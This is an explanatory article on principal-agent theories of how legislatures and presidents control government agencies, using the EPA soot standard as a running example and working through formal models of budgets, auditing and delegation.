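# Principal-Agent Theories of Political Control over Bureaucracy

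## Principals, agents and the problem of controlling government agencies

Principal-agent theories of political control are political science models of how elected officials get unelected officials to carry out the policies they want. A principal, such as a legislature or a president, delegates a task to an agent, which has its own aims and better information. Brierley, Lowande and colleagues (2023), in *Bureaucratic Politics*, attribute the principal's difficulty in controlling the agent to hidden action (the agent does things the principal cannot observe) and hidden information (the agent knows things the principal does not). The theories are meant to explain when and how principals get what they want despite these problems.

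The literature focuses heavily on the United States. Of the 133 articles on bureaucracy that Brierley and colleagues found in three leading political science journals for 2000 to 2022, 64 dealt only with the United States, while India, the next most studied country, had six. This focus has weakened in recent years, but most of the theory was developed with Congress and the federal agencies in mind.

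### One delegation: how much soot is too much

In December 1970 Congress added section 109 to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. Congress left it to the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits for pollutants that, in the Administrator's judgment, are "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". The Congressional Research Service points out in *Air Quality Standards* that cost is not part of that judgment. Here Congress is the principal and EPA the agent. Congress delegated the decision because few legislators can weigh an epidemiological study and the science keeps changing.

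Discretion is the range of choices the law leaves to the agency, and in this case it is wide. In 2024 EPA cut the annual limit for fine particles, or soot, from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026) reports that the agency's scientific advisers all agreed that 12 was inadequate, but a majority favoured a limit between 8 and 10 while a minority preferred 10 to 11. The Administrator could therefore have picked any number from 8 to 11 with the support of some advisers. Congress can see the number chosen, but not easily how far it reflects the studies or what EPA's leaders wanted anyway (hidden information), or how carefully the staff read those studies (hidden action).

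Politicians who delegate to an agency face two problems, bureaucratic drift and slack. Drift is the gap between the policy the enacting politicians wanted and the policy the agency carries out. The EPA would be drifting if it quietly softened its limits to spare industry the expense, because the law does not make cost a factor in setting them. Slack is too little effort or too much spending, as when an agency lets a required review lapse because nobody wants to do it. Open Casebook's *Who Controls Agency Discretion?*, a teaching text in administrative law, instead uses "slack" for an agent's pursuit of its own goals. The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. A bonus for hard work does not stop an energetic official who disagrees with the law from drifting, and may make the drift worse. Brierley and colleagues note that scholars of American politics mostly study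 drift, whereas those who work on other countries look more at absenteeism and corruption.

The later history of the soot limit shows that drift can be hard even to define. In 2025, under President Trump, EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down its own rule, arguing that the agency's previous leaders had exceeded their authority and ignored costs. The judges unanimously refused on June 26, 2026 (Daly, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*, 2026). In July a second federal court ordered EPA to identify the areas in breach of the limit by February 2027, according to *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group. Within about two years, the agency had set the limit and tried to get rid of it under the same statute. It is hard to say which action was drift,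 because the Congress of 1970 set no numerical limit to judge them against, and a president who wants a looser limit is also one of the agency's principals.

### What hidden information and hidden action cost

Delegation can be the right choice even when it leads to some drift. The lecture slides *Principal Agent Models of Legal Institutions* (Gailmard 2013) give a small example. The state of the world is a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and only the agent observes it. The principal wants policy to equal that number, while the agent wants policy one unit higher. The principal loses one point for every unit by which policy differs from the state of the world.

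If the principal decides alone, its best choice is 3, which misses by 2, 1, 0, 1 or 2 units depending on the state, for an average loss of 1.2. If it delegates, the agent always overshoots by one unit, so the loss is 1. The principal therefore does better to delegate, even though it knows the agent is biased. If the agent's bias were two units, delegating would produce a loss of 2, and the principal should decide alone. This is the basic reasoning behind the ally principle, which predicts that principals delegate more to agents whose preferences are closer to their own.

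In Gailmard's example of hidden action, voters are the principal and a politician is the agent. Each term the politician divides a budget *b* between public services *g* and private benefits *r*, so that *r* + *g* = *b*. Voters re-elect the politician if services meet their standard, and otherwise elect an identical replacement. If the standard is too high, the politician does better to take the whole budget once and leave. If money next term is worth a fraction δ of money now, meeting the standard forever is worth (*b* − *g*)/(1 − δ) to the politician, and taking the whole budget once is worth *b*, so the highest standard voters can enforce is *g* = δ*b*. With a budget of 100 and δ at 0.9, the politician provides 90 in services and keeps 10.

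The voters in this example can see the spending, which is why Gailmard prefers the term "uncontrollable actions" to the economists' usual "moral hazard." Observation alone does not remove the loss. A legislature is in much the same position when it can watch an agency but can threaten it with only a weak penalty.

### Weber and the information monopoly

The idea that officials hold the advantage is much older than principal-agent models. Max Weber, in the chapter on bureaucracy in *Economy and Society* (English edition 1968), argued that the political master always faces the trained official as a dilettante faces an expert. He thought this held whether the master was a parliament, an elected president, a hereditary monarch or the people acting through referendums.

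Weber, a German sociologist, argued that officials' advantage over their political masters comes from knowledge, and that officials increase it through secrecy. Modern states cannot do without officials, but he did not think this explained their power, observing that slaves were indispensable to slave economies and had no power as a result. Diplomacy and military planning need some concealment, but in Weber's account officials extend the "office secret" far beyond such cases, resist parliamentary investigations and prefer a poorly informed parliament. His best-known example is Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose decrees abolishing serfdom failed because officials ignored them.

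On this view, an absolute monarch like Frederick was worse placed than a constitutional king because he had only his officials' word, while the king could also learn something from public criticism of the administration. The central difficulty is therefore an information monopoly, in which only the agent knows the facts the principal needs to judge its work, rather than expertise as such. A principal who knows less than the agent can still manage if somebody else knows as much as the agent and is willing to talk. Weber described rulers who surrounded themselves with councils of experts so that the experts would check one another. Congress did something similar in 1977, when it amended section 109 to require an independent seven-member scientific committee to review the air standards every five years. However, the Administrator appoints the committee, which weakens the design.

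Weber's evidence is illustrative, and he left open whether the power of bureaucracy was growing. He also described how Bismarck, who had made his ministers wholly dependent on him, was surprised to find when he resigned as chancellor that they went on running their offices as if nothing much had happened. Weber added that trained officials will work even for an enemy who occupies the country and changes the people at the top. These examples do not obviously fit with Frederick's ignored decrees. Weber gave no rule for predicting when officials will obey a new master and when they will quietly carry on as before, which is roughly the problem later theories address.

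### From insurance to government

Principal-agent theory took its tools from the economics of insurance. An insurer cannot observe how careful a policyholder is, and a policy that covers every loss removes the reason to be careful. Insurers therefore cover less than the full loss, for example by having the policyholder pay a deductible, the first part of any claim. Parra and Winter (2023) write in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* that this problem, in its most general form, is identical to the hidden-action principal-agent problem. Hidden information corresponds to adverse selection in insurance. In *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Magazinnik compares the smoker who signs up for health insurance to the ideologue who signs up for a government career.

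Economists applied the same reasoning to the firm, where a manager's share of the profits serves the same purpose as an insurance deductible. Moe (1984), in *The New Economics of Organization*, then introduced it to political scientists. The approach he described treats organisations as bundles of contracts, concentrates on control within hierarchies and uses formal principal-agent models. He argued that theorists of politics had studied voting and markets closely but had largely neglected hierarchy, which is the essence of a public agency.

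Principal-agent theory had to change considerably when it was applied to government agencies instead of firms. A firm can judge performance by its bottom line (*Principled Agents*, The American Interest, 2013), but the EPA earns no profit that Congress could measure or share with the staff. Congress also cannot make much use of pay. Magazinnik's lectures set out a model by Gailmard and John Patty in which the incentive is discretion instead of money. Officials in this model acquire expertise because they expect to use it to move policy towards their own views, so the principal has to accept some policy drift in exchange for competence.

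Public agents also have several principals with different aims. The national commission on the September 11 attacks complained of this when it urged Congress to create a single point of oversight for homeland security (cited in Clinton, Lewis and Selin 2013). Some public agents also help choose their principals, whereas employees of a firm seldom get to pick the board. *Political Control and the Power of the Agent* (Moe 2006) showed that American schoolteachers and their unions are active and influential in electing the authorities that nominally govern them.

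Because of these differences, theorists shifted their attention from rewards for results to the procedures an agency must follow. Some went further and argued that a principal may gain by giving up control. For instance, a government's promise of low inflation is easier to believe if ministers cannot give orders to the central bank. In *Delegation, Control, and the Study of Public Bureaucracy* (2012), Moe called the field's progress "astonishing" but complained that technical questions had taken over and that the standard form of the theory had become limiting and even misleading.

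### The American cast and its tools

Congress deals with agencies mainly through committees, which draft the laws, hold hearings and decide on spending. More than one committee usually has jurisdiction over an agency. The president nominates agency heads and supervises them through the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget and contains a smaller office that reviews draft regulations. But no president can run the executive branch alone. *Reputation and Accountability*, a Caltech thesis, argues that some loss of control is inevitable even when presidents delegate to advisers they chose themselves.

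Several thousand political appointees serve under the president, mostly in senior posts, and a small share of them need the Senate's approval. Career staff stay on from one administration to the next and hold much of the expertise that Weber had in mind. When somebody sues, judges decide whether an agency has kept within the law. The agencies formally belong to the executive branch, but, as Open Casebook remarks, would-be principals in all three branches compete to control them, and an agency may be able to play one off against another.

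Scholars usually sort the tools of control by timing. Ex ante controls are in place before the agency acts, and ex post controls come afterwards.

| Timing | Tool | Who uses it | The soot limit as an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | Wording of the statute | Congress and the president | Limits must protect health, whatever the cost |
| Ex ante | Procedures | Congress | Public comment on proposed limits, five-yearly reviews, a science committee |
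| Ex ante | Appointments | President and Senate | Choice of the Administrator |
| Ex post | Hearings | Committees | Questions to the Administrator about a new limit |
| Ex post | Money | Congress | A smaller budget, or a ban on spending to enforce the limit |
| Ex post | Regulatory review | President's budget office | Objections to a draft limit |
| Ex post | Reversal by statute | Congress and the president | A new law that fixes a different number |
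| Ex post | Lawsuits | Judges | The 2026 ruling that kept the limit at 9 |

Procedures can slow an agency down, and legislators can also use them for deck-stacking, that is, to give favoured groups more weight in the agency's decisions. The distinction between ex ante and ex post control is less clear than the table suggests. The budget office reviews regulations before they take effect, and Open Casebook counts this as ex post only because the agency has already drafted something by then. More importantly, ex post tools can affect an agency's decisions in advance, because an official who expects a hostile hearing or a lawsuit may change course before either happens.

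### Why control is hard to prove

Suppose that for five years no committee holds a hearing on an agency, cuts its budget or overturns one of its rules. The agency's staff may be avoiding anything they know a committee would punish, or the committees may be ignoring the agency while it does as it likes. The public record is the same in both cases, a problem known as observational equivalence. In Gailmard's election example, the politician meets the standard every term and voters never remove anyone. A researcher who counted removals would find none, even though the threat of removal keeps the politician in line.

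McGrath (2013), in *Congressional Oversight Hearings and Policy Control*, argues that under principal-agent logic Congress can sometimes control agencies without oversight. Frequent hearings are also weak evidence of control. McGrath argues that committees hold hearings mainly in response to agencies whose policy preferences differ from their own, so the agencies questioned most could well be the least obedient.

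The theory's flexibility adds to the problem. Gailmard asks whether there is any pattern that some principal-agent model cannot explain. The question is fair, because the theory can accommodate both silence from an agency's overseers and constant hearings. Progress depends on finding situations in which an obedient agency and an unwatched one would behave differently. A change of president or committee might reveal such a situation, as might an experiment that introduces monitoring in some places and not in others. Statutes, budgets, court rulings and surveys of officials each show the relationship at a different point, and each can mislead in its own way. It therefore makes sense to consider each kind of evidence separately, starting with the formal models, which specify what obedience and autonomy should look like.

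## Formal models: budgets when only the agency knows its costs

Weber thought that officials gained from keeping their masters poorly informed, but he had no way to calculate how much. The economist William Niskanen supplied one in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), which concluded that most agencies are too large and grow too fast. *Formal Models of Legislative/Administrative Interaction* (Gill 1995) calls Niskanen's model the forerunner of formal work on bureaucracy and its most cited example.

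Niskanen made the core of the argument before the book, in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968). He argued that officials want salary, perquisites, reputation, power, patronage, and an agency that is easy to manage and easy to change, and that all of these rise with the agency's total budget. Even an official who cares only about the public interest needs money to act on it. Niskanen therefore assumed that the head of an agency seeks the largest budget available, provided it covers the cost of what the agency has promised.

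### Niskanen's take-it-or-leave-it offer

Niskanen's agency offers the legislature a whole year's programme for a whole year's budget, rather than setting a price per unit and letting the legislature choose how much to buy. The agency knows its own costs and how much the legislature would pay for any amount of output, while the legislature knows only its own valuation. The legislature gets nothing if it refuses, so it will accept any programme worth at least as much to it as the budget. The agency therefore proposes the most expensive of these programmes that it can deliver.

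Suppose a legislature values *Q* inspections a year at 100*Q* − *Q*², so each extra inspection is worth less than the one before. If an inspection costs 60, the efficient number is 20. Those 20 are worth 1,600 and cost 1,200, which leaves a surplus of 400. The agency instead offers 40 inspections for 2,400. That is both what they are worth to the legislature and what they cost to carry out, so the agency has used up the whole surplus on the extra 20 inspections, which cost more than they are worth.

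At a unit cost of 40, the efficient number of inspections is 30, which yields a surplus of 900. The agency now asks for 50, because the programme's value peaks there at 2,500 and a larger request would not bring in more money. The 50 inspections cost only 2,000, leaving 500 as slack. The other 400 of the surplus is lost on the 20 excess inspections.

In the first case, the agency does every inspection as cheaply as possible, and Niskanen observed that no study of its efficiency would find any waste. The fault lies in the size of the programme. In the second case, there is waste, but the agency has no reason to help anyone find it. Nor can an investigator infer it from the budget, because any unit cost from 0 to 50 leads to the same offer of 50 inspections for 2,500. Niskanen concluded more generally that an analyst may be unable to work out such an agency's costs from its budget and output,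 which reflect only what the agency thinks the legislature will pay.

The offer works only if the legislature cannot ask for less output. Friedman writes in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* that the agency must therefore exaggerate the cost of every lower level of output until none looks worth buying. The agency with a unit cost of 60 would have to persuade the legislature that 20 inspections cost more than 1,600.

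In the model, an agency has a reason to save money only while its unit cost is above 50, because each saving then lets it promise more inspections and collect a larger budget. Niskanen expected new agencies and those facing rising costs to be careful with money. He expected older agencies and those with fast-growing demand not to care. His remedies were competition between agencies and greater use of private firms.

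The assumption that the legislature gets nothing if it refuses an offer matters a good deal. Gill's survey describes a variant by Romer and Rosenthal (1978) in which spending can fall back to last year's level instead. If last year's programme provided 20 inspections for 1,200, worth a net 400 to the legislature, any new offer must leave the legislature with at least 400 instead of zero. An agency with a unit cost of 60 then cannot expand at all, while one with a unit cost of 40 can get 2,100 for its 50 inspections, which includes slack of 100.

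### Making the agency quote a price

Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, objected that Niskanen's legislature behaves irrationally. It pays the agency the full value that legislators place on the output and does not try to gain from the exchange, even though real legislatures make the final budget decision. Miller and Moe kept Niskanen's budget-maximizing agency but gave the legislature a committee that bargains. The committee pays a flat amount per unit of output and chooses the quantity itself, so the agency cannot make an all-or-nothing offer.

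The outcome then depends heavily on whether the committee or the agency reveals its information first. Suppose the committee starts by revealing how many inspections it would buy at each price, which in the example is (100 − *p*)/2 at a price of *p*. The agency can then work out that a price of 50 brings in the most money, 1,250 for 25 inspections. If its true unit cost is 40, it quotes 50 and keeps 250 as slack. If its true unit cost is 60, it cannot cover its costs at 50, so it quotes 60.

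If the committee hides its valuation and makes the agency go first, the agency no longer knows whether exaggerating its costs will raise its budget. In the example, quoting 50 instead of 40 would raise the budget from 1,200 to 1,250, but if the legislature had valued the inspections at 70*Q* − *Q*², it would have cut the budget from 600 to 500. Miller and Moe show that an agency with no information about demand does best to promise, at each possible price, as much output as that price will cover. This reveals its true average cost.

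| Unit cost | Arrangement | Inspections | Budget | Slack | Legislature's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | All-or-nothing offer | 50 | 2,500 | 500 | 0 |
| 40 | Price quoted, valuation revealed | 25 | 1,250 | 250 | 625 |
| 40 | Price quoted, valuation hidden | 30 | 1,200 | 0 | 900 |
| 60 | All-or-nothing offer | 40 | 2,400 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | Price quoted, valuation revealed | 20 | 1,200 | 0 | 400 |
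| 60 | Price quoted, valuation hidden | 20 | 1,200 | 0 | 400 |

When the unit cost is 40 and the legislature has revealed how much it values inspections, the agency does too few inspections rather than too many. Contracting the work out to a private monopolist would make the shortfall worse. To maximize profit, the monopolist would quote a price of 70 per inspection and carry out only 15, leaving the legislature a net gain of 225.

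It is less clear how much of the legislature's advantage survives in practice, because it depends on the agency not knowing the committee's valuation. Miller and Moe accept that each decision a committee makes reveals something about its demand, and a member who favours the agency may also leak the valuation. But committee members and their constituents' demands change, so past decisions are an imperfect guide. The per-unit price is more robust because it doesn't require secrecy. If the committee drops it and reveals its valuation, the agency can again match its reported costs to whatever the committee would pay, which restores Niskanen's result.

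His result also returns if the committee favors the agency. Miller and Moe divide the legislature into three equal groups that share the cost equally, and let the group that values inspections most control the committee. The committee then needs the middle group's votes to pass its bill. If the top group accounts for two thirds of the total value of the first inspections and the middle group for one third, the agency with a unit cost of 60 gets its 40 inspections whether or not anyone conceals information. But if the middle group's share falls to a quarter, it will approve only 15, fewer than the efficient 20, so an agency can be too small even when its strongest supporters control the committee.

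Miller and Moe concluded that the legislature's own organisation is mostly to blame for oversized government. They admitted that nobody yet knew how representative committees were or how much they revealed, though they cited studies of budgeting that stressed the frugality of appropriations committees, which counts against Niskanen's picture. They also warned against reforms that make politicians spell out their aims and values in detail before setting budgets, since agencies could exploit the information. That warning seems too strong as a general rule, because a reform that also revealed the agency's true costs could still leave the legislature better off.

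### Audits, and why padding survives them

A legislature can get at the truth indirectly by hiding its valuation, or it can check what the agency reports. In *Bureaucratic Expertise versus Legislative Authority*, Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen (1985) model politicians who expect the agency to deceive them and set up monitoring in response. Gill illustrates their starting point with the armed forces. Members of Congress can find out what a tank should cost, but they rely on defence officials to tell them how much security one more tank provides. In the model, the agency exaggerates up to the point where the extra budget no longer justifies the risk of a penalty.

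In this model, even imperfect monitoring reduces deception, whether or not the legislature conceals its demand. A risk-averse agency head will also deceive less if the legislature makes its demand or penalties harder to predict. Gill reports less intuitive results, including cases where greater uncertainty makes risk-seeking agency heads more cautious and leads some risk-averse ones to deceive more.

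Bendor and colleagues also found that whether an agency wants to exaggerate its costs depends on how sharply the legislature cuts its purchases when the price rises. In the inspection example, an agency with a true unit cost of 60 that quoted 70 would sell 15 inspections instead of 20, and its budget would fall from 1,200 to 1,050. Accurate reports from such an agency are therefore weak evidence of its honesty.

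Monitoring costs money in these models, so the legislature has to decide when to do it. Banks (1989), in *Agency Budgets, Cost Information, and Auditing*, analysed a legislature that receives a budget request and can accept it, reject it, or pay for an audit and then impose a budget equal to the true cost. The legislature will not audit when the expected benefit is smaller than the expense.

In a simplified version of the model, half of all agencies have low costs and half have high costs. A low-cost agency that claims to have high costs gains 40 if the legislature doesn't audit it. An audit costs the legislature 10 and always reveals the agency's true costs. If the audit exposes a false claim, the legislature recovers the 40. The agency also suffers a penalty of 40, perhaps in damaged careers, but the legislature receives no money from this penalty.

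If the legislature audited every high claim, no agency would lie and the audits would be wasted. If it audited none, every low-cost agency would lie and audits would be well worth paying for. Neither situation can last, so both sides end up mixing their behaviour:

- Suppose the legislature audits a share *q* of high claims. A lie then earns the agency 40(1 − *q*) − 40*q* on average, which is zero when *q* is one half.
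- Suppose low-cost agencies lie with probability *x*. The share of high claims that are false is *x*/(1 + *x*). An audit pays for itself when that share times 40 equals 10, so the share must be one quarter and *x* must be one third.

If 300 of 600 agencies have low costs and 100 of those claim high costs, the legislature receives 400 high-cost claims. It audits 200 of them, finds 50 lies and recovers 2,000, which is what the audits cost. The other 50 liars keep a total of 2,000. The legislature is 4,000 worse off than if every agency had told the truth without being audited.

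The legislature could do better with a binding promise. If agencies believed that it would audit slightly more than half of all high claims, none of them would lie. It would then audit about 150 of the 300 honest claims, at a cost of about 1,500. But once the claims have arrived and all of them are honest, each audit costs 10 and recovers nothing, so a legislature that is free to change its mind will cancel the audits. Agencies can foresee this, so some of them lie, and their lies make auditing worthwhile. A principal that cannot commit to auditing therefore never ends padding entirely.

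Harsher penalties do not reduce lying. If the penalty rises from 40 to 120, the legislature needs to audit only a quarter of high claims to deter lying, so it audits less, and low-cost agencies still lie a third of the time. Cheaper audits do reduce lying. If the cost of an audit falls from 10 to 5, the lying rate drops to one seventh. Expert offices of the kind some legislatures have built could make audits cheaper. A legislature might also commit itself to auditing, either by requiring a fixed number of audits in law or by giving the job to a separate office that has to carry them out.

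Audit statistics can also be misleading in this game. One audit in four uncovers a lie, and that rate depends on the cost of an audit relative to the money it recovers. If three quarters of agencies had low costs instead of half, far fewer of the low-cost agencies would lie, only one in nine, but a quarter of audits would still find a false claim. A steady rate of discovery is therefore poor evidence that agencies are no more honest than before. Auditing also deters lying even though three audits in four find nothing, since every low-cost agency would lie without it.

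Politicians can also get information from people outside government. Banks and Weingast (1992), in *The Political Control of Bureaucracies under Asymmetric Information*, modelled interest groups that tell politicians how a regulator is performing. Politicians design the agency expecting it to exploit what it knows. A major consequence in the model is that agencies serve organised groups, so getting politicians better information this way disadvantages people who have no organisation to speak for them.

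### Do officials want the largest budget?

Niskanen's predictions depend heavily on what officials want. Gill describes an early alternative by Migué and Bélanger, in which managers also value slack, meaning spending that does not add to output, such as surplus staff. In the extreme case, an agency wants only slack and can still make an all-or-nothing offer. At a unit cost of 60, it would propose 20 inspections for 1,600 and keep 400 as slack. It does the efficient amount of work but overcharges for it, whereas Niskanen's agency does twice the efficient amount at the lowest possible cost. A researcher who looked only for excessive output or only for waste would therefore miss one of the two problems.

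Niskanen himself moved in this direction with a revised model that, as Miller and Moe note, gave officials a more complex set of aims. *Bureaucrats and Politicians* (Niskanen 1975) focuses on the discretionary budget, the money left after the agency has covered the minimum cost of its output. According to the paper, the size of this budget reflects how the system rewards officials, not the priorities of Congress. This is a substantial concession, because an agency that cares about the money left over has less reason to expand its programme until nothing remains.

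The evidence on rewards also weakens the original version of Niskanen's theory. He listed salary first among officials' motives, yet the link between an agency's growth and its officials' pay is weak. The studies that André Blais and Stéphane Dion collected in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991) gave the theory mixed support at best. The weak link to pay does not refute the theory outright, since officials might still want large budgets for the power or reputation they bring, but those motives are much harder to test than salary.

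The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy offered a different account of self-interest in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991). A larger budget is a collective good for an agency's officials, because each has to work for it but the whole agency shares the benefits. A senior official may gain more by changing the job itself. Dunleavy's "bureau-shaping" officials prefer small, elite units that do interesting work close to the centre of power, and they are happy to pass routine services and their risks to contractors or separate agencies. Britain's Next Steps programme, which moved service delivery out of central departments, fits this pattern. Under Niskanen's theory, senior officials should have fought the programme because it took large budgets away from them.

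Dunleavy also argued that overspending cannot be inherent in bureaucracy if a change of political will at the top is enough to make the state behave differently. A defender of Niskanen can reply that officials may press for larger budgets and still lose to a determined government. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test with spending totals, because a budget could stay flat whether or not officials wanted it to grow.

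## Formal models: delegating to an expert who may disagree

The agency in Niskanen's model hides what its programmes cost. In another family of models, the agency knows better than the legislature what a policy will do and wants a different result, so the danger is policy drift rather than slack.

### When delegation pays

In the standard model, the outcome is the chosen policy plus a condition that only the agent observes. For soot, the policy is the legal limit, the condition is how harmful soot is, and the outcome is the harm that remains. The principal's ideal point, the outcome it likes best, is 0. The agent's ideal point is *b*, which measures its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and its ideal point, so a miss of 2 causes a loss four times as large as a miss of 1.

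If the condition is equally likely to fall anywhere from −3 to 3, a principal that keeps the decision does best by setting policy at 0, and the outcome then equals the condition. The principal's expected loss is the average squared value of the condition, which is its variance, 3. An agent that makes the decision can see the condition and offset it exactly, so the outcome is always *b* and the principal loses *b*². The principal therefore does better by delegating when *b*² is less than 3, that is, when *b* is below about 1.73.

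The ally principle follows because *b*² grows with *b*. The model also implies that the less the principal knows about the condition, the more it gains by delegating, which Anesi and Seidmann (2009) call the uncertainty principle in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*. If the condition is equally likely to fall anywhere from −6 to 6, its variance is 12, and the principal does better by delegating up to a bias of about 3.46.

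Squared losses are convenient but not essential. If losses simply equal the distance, as in Gailmard's five-state example, the principal benefits from delegating up to a bias of 1.5. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, found that surprisingly few results in this literature depend on risk aversion. Many more depend on the assumption that uncertainty is fixed, meaning that the condition shifts the outcome of every policy by the same amount. Under this assumption, an official who knows the condition can reach any outcome, including one the principal dislikes. If learning how one programme works revealed little about the others, an agency could less easily use its knowledge for its own ends.

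### Limits on discretion

A statute can let an agency choose within limits, so Congress rarely has to either decide everything or decide nothing. The economist Bengt Holmström worked out the best limits for a simple case. In this case, the condition is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and it now stands for the policy the principal would choose if it knew the facts. The agent always wants a policy *b* higher than that.

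The principal wants a cap but not a floor, because the agent never wants to go too low. With a bias of 0.2 and a cap of 0.8, the agent chooses the policy it prefers whenever the condition is below 0.6. When the condition is higher, the agent wants more than 0.8 and settles for the cap. The principal then knows only that the condition is between 0.6 and 1, and its best guess is the midpoint, 0.8.

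The best cap equals the principal's best guess of the condition in the cases where the cap binds. A higher cap would make policy too high on average in those cases, and a lower one would make it too low. A cap of *c* binds when the condition is above *c* − *b*, and the average condition in that range is (*c* − *b* + 1)/2. Setting this average equal to *c* gives *c* = 1 − *b*. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, derive the same rule for a wider class of preferences and distributions.

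| Bias | Loss if the principal decides | Loss with full delegation | Best cap | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.3, full delegation is worse than no delegation, but delegation with a cap is better than either. The cap raises the limit below which delegation is better than no delegation from a bias of about 0.29 to 0.5. At a bias of 0.5, the agent wants a policy of at least 0.5 whatever the condition, so a cap of 0.5 leaves it no choice.

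David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, in *Delegating Powers* (1999), used a similar limit to study Congress. In their model, an agency may move policy up to *D* in either direction from a fixed point. In the example with conditions from −3 to 3, the best *D* is 3 − *b*, so an agency with a bias of 1 may move policy up to 2. This limit reduces the principal's expected loss from 1 under full delegation to about 0.78.

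The ally principle now makes two predictions. The first is that the principal prefers to appoint an agent with a smaller bias, and the second is that the principal gives a closer agent more discretion. The first can hold even when the second fails. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo 2010) points to a model by John Huber and Nolan McCarty in which officials are not very capable. In that model, the legislature gives a distant agency more discretion than a close one, yet would still rather appoint the close one. Tests of the discretion prediction that use statutes have had mixed results.

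Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that the best set of permitted decisions is an unbroken range when the principal's and agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned. In other cases, the principal may do better to forbid some decisions in the middle instead of only setting a cap.

These results also assume that agencies obey the limits. Gailmard (2001), in *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion*, let agencies subvert them. In his model, officials want subversion to be difficult because of how it affects the discretion they receive, while legislators want it to be fairly easy. He also gives a different reason why disagreement reduces delegation. A legislature that distrusts an agency learns more about the policy itself, and then needs the agency less.

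### Asking for advice instead

A principal could keep the decision and ask the expert what to do. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) analysed this arrangement, assuming that the expert can say anything without penalty and that the principal does not commit in advance to a response. The expert has a reason to exaggerate, and the principal knows this.

With conditions from 0 to 1 and a bias of 0.2, the expert can credibly reveal only whether the condition is above or below 0.1. The principal then sets policy at the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.55 if the condition is above 0.1 and 0.05 if it is below. An expert who sees a condition of exactly 0.1 wants a policy of 0.3, which is equally far from both, so experts on either side of 0.1 have no reason to lie. The principal's expected loss is 0.061, lower than the 0.083 from deciding alone but higher than the 0.040 from full delegation.

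Once the bias reaches 0.25, advice conveys no information, but full delegation is still better than deciding without information until the bias reaches about 0.29. So in this example, full delegation beats advice whenever the advice contains any information. Wouter Dessein (2002) studied the choice more generally. Foerster and Habermacher, who extended his analysis to experts who charge for advice, report that he found decision-makers often delegate to avoid losing information. A decision-maker whose aims differ considerably from the expert's may instead keep authority and accept vague advice.

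Delegation with a cap does better still, with a loss of 0.029, because the principal has committed itself. Anesi and Seidmann point out that offering an agent a fixed set of permitted decisions is equivalent to asking for advice after promising exactly how to respond to every message. That promise is hard to keep, because when an agency with a known bias of 0.2 chooses 0.5, the legislature can work out that the right policy was 0.3 and would like to overrule the agency. An agency that expects to be overruled will disguise what it knows, so the legislature again gets only vague advice. Slow and difficult lawmaking may therefore help a legislature use its agencies' expertise, because it makes overruling them harder.

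### When a closer agent is not a better one

The ally principle compares agents who differ only in their bias. It can fail if bias affects how much an agent learns, or if the agent's preferences don't ultimately determine policy.

**Expertise that officials must acquire.** Much of what an official needs to know, such as an agency's records and the fine points of its policies, is worth little in other jobs. In Gailmard and Patty's *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), officials decide whether to make the effort to learn the condition, and the incentive is discretion rather than money. "Zealots" care about policy, "slackers" care only about pay, and the legislature cannot tell them apart. Officials who stay for a second period earn less than they would elsewhere.

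A slacker with expertise would be an ideal agent, because it would carry out the legislature's wishes without objecting. But slackers gain nothing from expertise, so they never acquire it, and they leave for better pay. Zealots will learn and stay if they expect enough discretion to use what they know. The legislature can therefore have either clerks with no expertise and no discretion, or experts who move policy towards their own views. Gailmard and Patty call the second arrangement "politicized competence". They conclude that "neutral competence", the traditional ideal of the civil service, is unattainable unless a zealot happens to want exactly what the legislature wants.

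In this model, job security strongly affects whether officials acquire expertise. Suppose expertise is worth 5 to a zealot in each period and costs 8 to acquire. Leaving pay aside, a zealot will learn if sure of serving two periods, but not for one. With only an even chance of keeping the job for the second, the expected benefit falls to 7.5, which is less than the cost, so the zealot will not learn. Protection from dismissal, often seen as a source of inefficiency, can therefore support expertise. A larger supply of zealots does not always help, because an official who expects a like-minded expert as a successor has less reason to stay.

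Clerks can still be the better choice when a policy involves little uncertainty or when zealots' views are very far from the legislature's, because expertise may not be worth the drift. The model rules out paying officials directly for expertise. Gailmard and Patty defend this assumption by noting that the US civil service had introduced financial incentives only recently and on a small scale.

A small bias can even be better than none among agents who all care about policy. Ball and Gao study an agent whose effort determines its chance of learning the condition. The principal can encourage effort by banning the decision the agent would make if it learned nothing. If conditions range from 0 to 1, an uninformed principal would choose 0.5, and an uninformed agent with a bias of 0.1 would choose 0.6. The principal can ban everything between 0.5 and 0.7. An agent that fails to learn the condition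 must then choose a policy it likes less than 0.6, and if it picks 0.5, the principal gets its preferred policy. With an unbiased agent, the same punishment would hurt both sides equally. The ban also removes some decisions that an informed agent could have used well, so the result holds only for small biases and certain levels of difficulty in learning the condition.

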